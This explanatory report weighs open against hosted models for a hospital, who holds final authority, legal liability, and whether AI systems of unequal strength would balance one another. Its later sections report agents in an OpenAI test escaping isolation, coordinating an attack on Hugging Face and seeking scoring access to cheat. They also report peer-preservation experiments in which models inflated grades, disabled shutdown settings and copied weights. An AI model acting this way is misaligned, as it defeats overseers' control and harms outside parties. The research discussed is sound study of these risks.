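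The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That lag is a poor guide to how much performance an operator would lose on a particular task by choosing an open-weight model for independence.

Suppose models go from 10% to 90% success on some task over eight months, following the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The odds of success then rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, so a four-month lag divides the odds by 9. If progress were four times slower, the same lag would divide them by only about 1.7.

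| Closed model's success | Open model four months behind, fast progress | Open model four months behind, slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 75% | 25% | 63% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% |

The loss in percentage points is largest in the middle of the curve, where the closed model has recently become useful. At the top, the loss is smaller, but a fall from 99% to 92% still means eight times as many errors, which matters if each error is a wrong dose. The gap widens on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that gets each step right 92% of the time.

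The hospital's own lag is also likely to exceed four months. Epoch's figure compares the best models of each kind, and a hospital without a server like Bonn's might be able to run only a much smaller one. Testing adds delay. If the hospital installs the best open model once a year, its lag starts at four months and grows to 16 before the next update, for an average of about ten.

On other tasks, a local model could match or even outperform the central one. Specially trained models have beaten much larger general ones on health records, though they have not yet beaten the best hosted models. A hospital should therefore measure the gap on its own cases, because a general index may overstate or understate it.

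### Who should have the last word?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, sets out two positions on who should decide when an AI system's action has serious consequences.

The first view gives the provider a privileged position. Providers test their models before anyone else uses them, so they are the first to see dangerous abilities, and they may be the only ones who can. Wang considers Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the clearest spokesman for this view. Amodei argues for testing and auditing the most advanced models, and for blocking or reversing releases that don't meet high enough safety standards.

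The second position gives final authority to the deployer, the organisation that authorises an action and bears the consequences. A provider might see only a request to change a setting, while the deployer knows that the change could stop payments to its customers. A provider also can't know who in the deployer's organisation may grant an exception to its rules. If the provider had the final say, it would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

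Wang concludes that the provider should decide whether to release a capability, the deployer should decide whether a particular action goes ahead, and both must agree when an action raises both kinds of risk. Companies differ in how well they govern themselves, so Wang would also let providers set minimum safeguards. To support the deployer's decisions, Wang favours *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, a system in which each important action has a record of its checks, assumptions, approval and outcome. The record stays with the action even if the company changes provider.

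This division is sensible, but Wang's comparison makes the case for deployers look stronger than it is. Wang scores the two positions on six criteria and favors deployers on five. Two of those five are how well an arrangement works across different providers' systems and how complete a record it leaves. Both matter most to a company that uses several providers, and Proof-Carrying Agent Actions offers both. Wang acknowledges being closer to that system than to its alternatives. Someone who cared mainly about catastrophes could give the sixth criterion, early detection of dangerous capabilities, more weight than the other five together. The two sides may also disagree less than Wang suggests, because Amodei's proposals concern which models companies may release and have little to do with who approves a hospital's prescriptions.

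A provider's rule about capabilities can also decide what happens in individual cases. When a safety classifier blocks a physician's question about a toxin, the provider is applying a general rule about dangerous knowledge, but it is also deciding what help this patient's physician gets, and the hospital cannot overrule it. A provider could reduce the conflict by checking hospitals in advance and giving them wider access, as Anthropic does with vetted partners for its Mythos models. The hospital would then depend on the provider's judgment of who deserves access.

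### Models that belong to their users

Some researchers would give more of the decision to the person the system serves. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that follow one person's health, habits and goals over time and aim to leave that person more capable. Its example is an older adult who misses a dose of medication. A reminder helps if the person forgot, but not if they are confused, have side effects or have decided to stop taking the drug. An agent needs a long and intimate record to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason not to keep that record with a provider.

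In their design, the user owns this memory and a model that predicts how the user might respond to different kinds of help. Local rules determine when to use a cloud model. For example, the agent could work out locally that the missed doses began a week after a new prescription, and ask the cloud model only whether that drug often causes nausea. The provider would receive one ordinary question instead of a detailed personal record.

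Ding and colleagues also argue for local models on political grounds. A few institutions develop and align most general-purpose models, although users differ in culture, relationships and ideas of a good life. If everyone relies on those models, these institutions gain influence over which goals people pursue. Local models would spread that influence more widely, at least if users could really change them. They also warn that keeping data on a device doesn't by itself make a system serve its user, and that current local agents don't clearly specify what they may remember and share.

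The main objection is that local control also removes a provider's safeguards. A provider can watch for misuse across millions of conversations, fix a weakness for every user at once and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic trained and deployed its new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and a user who controls the model can remove its built-in protections. The same applies to ordinary faults, so if a local model systematically misreads one drug's dose, each hospital has to find and fix the error separately.

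A mixed arrangement keeps some of these safeguards because the provider can still screen whatever reaches its own model, though with less context. A legitimate question about a lethal dose may look suspicious without the patient's history, and someone with bad intentions could have a local agent ask for a dangerous procedure in harmless-looking pieces. How serious the objection is depends on what the local model can do alone. Privacy seems more important for a small model that reminds people to take their tablets, but the provider's ability to refuse and withdraw matters much more when the model could give real help with a biological weapon.

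### Who answers in law?

In most legal systems, the patient can bring a claim against the hospital, whichever model made the mistake. American agency law requires an agent to be a person, so neither of the hospital's models is legally an agent, and each is closer to a tool. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. A hospital that blamed its on-site model would probably fail too.

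Agency law can still matter by analogy. If a principal gives outsiders good reason to believe that an agent has authority, the principal can be bound by what the agent does. A hospital that leaves its on-site model able to send opioid orders to an outside pharmacy might have to pay for them, even if nobody authorised the model to prescribe opioids.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them and inform the companies that build on them. Under stricter rules for high-risk systems, providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign trained staff to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Wang reads these rules as leaning towards the provider, though the deployer remains free to organise oversight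 with its own staff. Because the Act requires oversight by people, the on-site model's check on the hosted model would not satisfy it.

An amending law has postponed these high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Software that chooses drug doses would probably count as a medical device and so get the later date. The hospital should also check whether it counts as the model's provider, because an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider under the Act, with all the heavier duties. This might happen if the hospital used the hosted model for prescribing when the model's company had never offered it for that purpose.

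Product liability law lets patients seek compensation from the companies behind the models. The EU's new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product even when customers use it over a network. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal connection once the patient shows that it is likely.

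Advice is a difficult case because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. The patient could reply that faulty software calculated the dose, rather than a person writing it down. The patient's argument seems stronger the more automatically the hospital's system acts on the number, but the directive is too new for courts to have settled the point.

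Official guidance on agents mostly places responsibility on the deployer. Wang describes the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, as voluntary and built around each organisation's needs and risk tolerance. Under Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents, people remain accountable, and organisations should allocate responsibility clearly, both internally and with outside suppliers. Neither framework creates liability by itself, though a court could consult them when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care.

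### What this means for the hospital

Suppose the records show that the earlier error, an order for 450 milligrams of an antibiotic instead of 300, happened at the provider's end. The patient can still sue the hospital, which employed the physician, chose the system and let the order through. The hospital can then try to recover the money from the provider, but the contract may limit how much. If the damages are $500,000 and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees of $60,000, the hospital or its insurer pays the other $440,000, which is 88% of the loss.

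That outcome supports Wang's argument that the hospital should decide on each order. It is also a reason to negotiate the cap, since a provider that pays for little of the harm has less reason to prevent it.

The hospital can reduce its dependence before anything goes wrong. It could run its own model silently on every case it sends to the hosted one, and compare both answers with what physicians later decide. This would show which patients a suspension would affect, and how badly, without putting any of them at risk. It would also show when the open models had caught up enough for the hospital to stop paying for some of the consultations.

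The contract should give the hospital enough notice of changes to test a replacement. If testing takes six weeks and the provider has to give only 30 days' notice, the hospital will spend 12 days relying either on its own model alone or on a replacement it hasn't finished testing. No contract would have helped with the order that stopped Fable 5, because Anthropic received no notice to pass on. To prepare for a sudden stop like that, the hospital needs a fallback that staff have already tested and can switch on the same evening.

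## Would AI systems of unequal strength keep one another in balance?

AI systems of unequal strength would keep one another in balance only if none of them was stronger than all the others combined and the weaker ones could act together. Even then, the balance might not protect the people who depend on the systems. Nobody has yet seen several very strong systems compete for influence over the same economy, so most of the arguments are theoretical, though there is some recent evidence on how readily AI agents cooperate.

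### When strengths add

Suppose three systems have strengths of 5, 3 and 3, and a group prevails if its combined strength is greater than that of everyone outside it. Any two systems together are stronger than the third, so the strongest needs an ally. Its extra strength doesn't improve its bargaining position, because each of the three can win with either of the others. With strengths of 7, 3 and 3, the strongest can prevail alone because it is stronger than the other two combined.

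The leader has 45% of the total strength in the first case and 54% in the second. A leader with more than half prevails whatever the others do, but if it has less than half, the result depends on whether the weaker systems can agree. In the first case, if the two systems of strength 3 can't agree, the system of strength 5 can defeat them one at a time.

If the hospital's on-site model joins with a strength of 0.5 and the others have 5, 3 and 3, every winning group that includes it would also win without it, so nobody has a reason to offer it anything. But if the leader has 6, it exactly matches the two 3s combined, and whichever side the on-site model joins will win. The Shapley–Shubik index measures power by counting how often each party turns a losing group into a winning one as parties join in random order. In this second case, it gives the on-site model one sixth of the power, the same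 as each of the 3s. A weak party can therefore matter a great deal when the stronger ones are evenly matched, though a single update to one of them could end this advantage.

In practice, the strengths of allied systems may not simply add up. If the side with the best single plan wins, two systems at 3 still count for only 3, and a system at 5 beats them even when they work together. Two systems at 3 with different skills may count for more than 6. Defence may also be easier than attack. If an attacker needs twice the defender's strength, a leader at 7 can overcome one system at 3 but not two together. And if one of the weaker systems runs on computers rented from the leader, the leader can switch it off.

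### How fast a lead can grow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one system, or whoever controls it, to prevail over everyone else. Bostrom argues that such a lead is more likely if the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it is short compared with the leader's head start over competitors.

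The faster AI systems improve, the larger the advantage a given lead provides. If every system's strength doubles at the same rate, the leader is 2^(lag/doubling time) times as strong as a follower. With the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models, the leader would be 1.26 times as strong as each follower if strength doubled every year, and any two followers could outweigh it. If strength doubled every two months, the leader would be four times as strong as each follower, enough to match four of them combined. But nobody knows how to convert benchmark scores into this kind of strength, so the four-month estimate doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

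Governments and companies might keep the leader's share down. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. These measures would affect the balance differently, because a country with its own data centres has some strength of its own, while one that only rents access to the leader's model does not.

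### Agreements that leave out the weak

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that 20 superintelligences, systems far more capable than people, would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity, even if they all had different goals. People couldn't join their agreements because they couldn't reason reliably about the systems' code. A much weaker AI might be left out for the same reason.

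Strong systems can have reason to divide resources between themselves even if they dislike one another and want different things. Suppose two equally strong systems both want all of some resource worth 100, and a fight would destroy 40 of it. Fighting would give each an even chance of winning the remaining 60, for an expected 30, while splitting the resource peacefully would give each 50. Neither has to leave anything for a third party that is too weak to threaten them.

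But a better offer can break a deal. In the example with strengths of 5, 3 and 3, suppose the winners share 100. The two weaker systems agree to take 50 each. The strongest then offers one of them 60 and keeps 40. The system left out can now offer the strongest 50, and so on. No division is safe, because some pair always gets 67 or less in total and could do better by taking all 100.

The answer therefore depends mainly on whether AI systems can make binding agreements. If they can check each other's code and confirm that the others will keep their word, the strong ones could settle matters among themselves. Otherwise, alliances may keep shifting and a weak party may sometimes be valuable as an ally, but the risk of open conflict would also be higher.

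Current AI systems have no obvious way to check whether another system will keep an agreement. Nobody can read a language model's future behaviour from its parameters, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to basing trust on proofs, even between identical agents. More capable systems might find a method that people have missed. They might not need one if their owners can sign contracts that courts enforce, although people would then have a say in the agreement.

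### Making collusion hard

*Collusion* is secret cooperation among systems against the people they work for. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can prevent it and can therefore get trustworthy answers from a group of very capable systems, even if none of them is trustworthy on its own. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* extends this idea to large projects. Competing models propose and criticise plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry out limited parts of the chosen plan while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. Neither the whole arrangement nor any part of it has to be a superintelligent agent.

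According to Drexler, AI systems can collude more easily when there are few of them, they have similar histories and goals, they can communicate freely, and they meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Collusion is also easier when it can succeed without every system taking part. Developers can reverse each of these conditions and often have ordinary reasons to do so. For example, critics with different training catch more mistakes, and a model that keeps no memory between questions gives more stable results.

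Suppose 20 critics review a deceptive plan, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always reach the same decision, the chance is 90%. Differences among the critics therefore matter more than their number. But if one objection is enough to stop a plan, and each critic independently and mistakenly objects to 2% of good plans, the group will block about 33% of them.

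Those who share Yudkowsky's view reply that the critics wouldn't decide independently. If they would all do better by cooperating, and each could predict whether the others would, they might find a way to cooperate that the designers hadn't thought of. Drexler thinks this wrongly assumes that intelligence comes in the form of agents with their own aims. His reply seems strong for a model that answers one question and then stops, since it has no later reward to gain, but weaker for agents that work for days, keep notes and share files.

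Drexler's safeguards also conflict with the coalition example. Two 3s can restrain a 5 only if they coordinate, but limits on communication are meant to stop AI systems from coordinating. People could instead collect warnings from separate systems and decide on a joint response. This would work only if they could act quickly enough and the systems' owners could agree.

### Competition without a winner

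A balance of strength can still produce a bad outcome. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Competition rewards each company for automating more and moving faster. No system takes over or plans any harm, but together the companies use up resources that people need to live, and by then nobody can stop them.

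Suppose human review of AI decisions costs each of three companies $10 million a year, and a company that keeps it after the other two drop it also loses $20 million in sales. Once two have dropped it, the third saves $30 million by doing the same. All three might prefer that everyone keep human review, but they would need a rule that binds them all, and being equally strong doesn't give them one.

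Huang and colleagues saw a small version of this problem in simulated markets. AI sellers drifted into keeping prices high without instructions to do so or an explicit channel for agreeing on it. In another simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee for a guaranteed place in the queue. Two of them could favour each other and delay the rest. Telling agents to be fair or avoid collusion often didn't prevent collusion if the market's rules still rewarded it. The delayed agents were also AI systems, so AI agents don't automatically side with all other AI agents.

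### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The positions also differ on whether systems with similar training side with each other or with their principals. The largest body of evidence comes from a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the records on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

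Most of the messages were about the work. About 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked questions or made requests, and 6,700 reported results. Another 3,800 were mainly about coordination, such as who was responsible for a shared resource.

Nobody had put any of the agents in charge. One agent received notes from another with the same task, had a much larger budget left, and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work from it directly or through others. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. In the terms of the earlier section on authority, these agents had some real authority but no formal authority.

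The agents also developed conventions for objecting to one another's plans, with mixed results. One asked whether to email an outside researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea after another vetoed it as manipulative. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal and then went ahead.

The agents seem to have joined mainly because they wanted the same thing. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they hoped to learn enough about the scoring to cheat. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping the others. (An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check these labels in detail.)

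Shared interests don't explain everything, because some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain about three passes, but an agent that cared only about its own score would refuse. Some agents agreed to such experiments, occasionally under pressure. Several of them believed their own chances were already close to zero.

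The agents rarely sided with their principals. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, although many recognised that it was outside their instructions. A few declined to take part or limited what they did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did.

This fits most of Drexler's account. The agents were similar, communicated freely, interacted repeatedly and could succeed without those that refused. The exception is their number, because cooperation did not break down even with 1,200 participants. The incident also shows that a plan to keep agents apart gives no protection if they find another channel.

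It is much weaker evidence about systems of unequal strength. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so two different models did cooperate, but both came from the same company and had the same kind of task. The agent that handed out work had a larger budget than the agent it took over from, but not greater ability. One agent's success also took nothing away from the others, whereas the 5 and the 3s have to divide what they win. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. None of this shows whether a strong model would share its gains with a weak one from another company or exclude it.

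The records were so extensive that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of them, which adds some uncertainty. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Models that protect other models

Experiments on *peer preservation* test loyalty more directly, by asking a model to do something that will lead to another agent's shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeats a study by Potter and colleagues with five models. Depending on the test, the model had to grade an agent whose work deserved a failing mark or manage files on a server that held the other agent's weights (its parameters). The researchers looked for inflated grades, disabled shutdown settings, unauthorised copies of the weights, and models that followed the rules only when they believed someone was watching.

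Models protected the other agent more often when records described it as a good colleague (trust score 9.5 out of 10) than when they described it as a bad one (2.1). Most repeated tests showed the same trend as the original study. The size of the effect is less certain because the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points.

The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in this test protected people and AI agents to a similar extent. This counts against a special loyalty to other AIs, but the models disobeyed their principals to protect both.

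The test could easily have missed a moderate preference for AI agents. The write-up gives the number of runs per condition as 50 in one place and 100 in another. At rates of around 30%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points with 50 runs and about 13 with 100.

The study also compared five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Smaller models tended to protect the other agent more, although the rate did not fall steadily with size. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for any arrangement in which a weak system checks a strong one. After a year of working well with the hosted model, the hospital's on-site model might score it too highly, so the hospital should at least keep that history out of the evaluation. But the small models may not have been loyal at all. The researchers suggest they may have learned less from safety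 training, or acted without intending to protect anyone.

Giving models more time to reason made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. These experiments provide little evidence about alliances, because the working relationship existed only in the records and the other agent could offer nothing in return for being saved. A model that spares a colleague under these conditions might still abandon a weaker partner if a stronger one offered it more.

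### Rules for many agents

Some researchers want to design the setting in which agents interact instead of relying on a balance to develop by itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents with different skills. No single agent would then look especially powerful, so testing models one at a time could miss the danger. The paper proposes controlled markets for agents, with auditable records, reputations and oversight of the group as a whole. OpenAI's agents illustrate why group oversight matters. Wijk and colleagues believe these agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone.

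Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, favours AI systems that each serve a particular community and stay within its limits. This would make it harder for one system to gain power everywhere, but it would not necessarily restrain a strong system that already existed. For example, a hundred local systems with a strength of 0.1 each would outweigh a leader with a strength of 7 only if at least 71 of them acted together.

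In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) look for balance in society as a whole. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, because of what these systems do, without claiming that they are persons. Each actor can hold economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic power is influence over what people know, and narrative power is influence over the stories they tell about it. They want each actor to check the others, on the model of a federal constitution, and limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies.

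This approach has the advantage of accounting for a system's dependence on people for electricity, customers and legal permission, which could remain even if the system outweighed every other AI. But the actors may not be independent. Suppose AI systems have a strength of 4, and enterprises, the state and people have 3 each. The other three together outweigh the AI systems by 9 to 4. If the AI systems instead act for the enterprises that own them, those two outweigh the state and people by 7 to 6.
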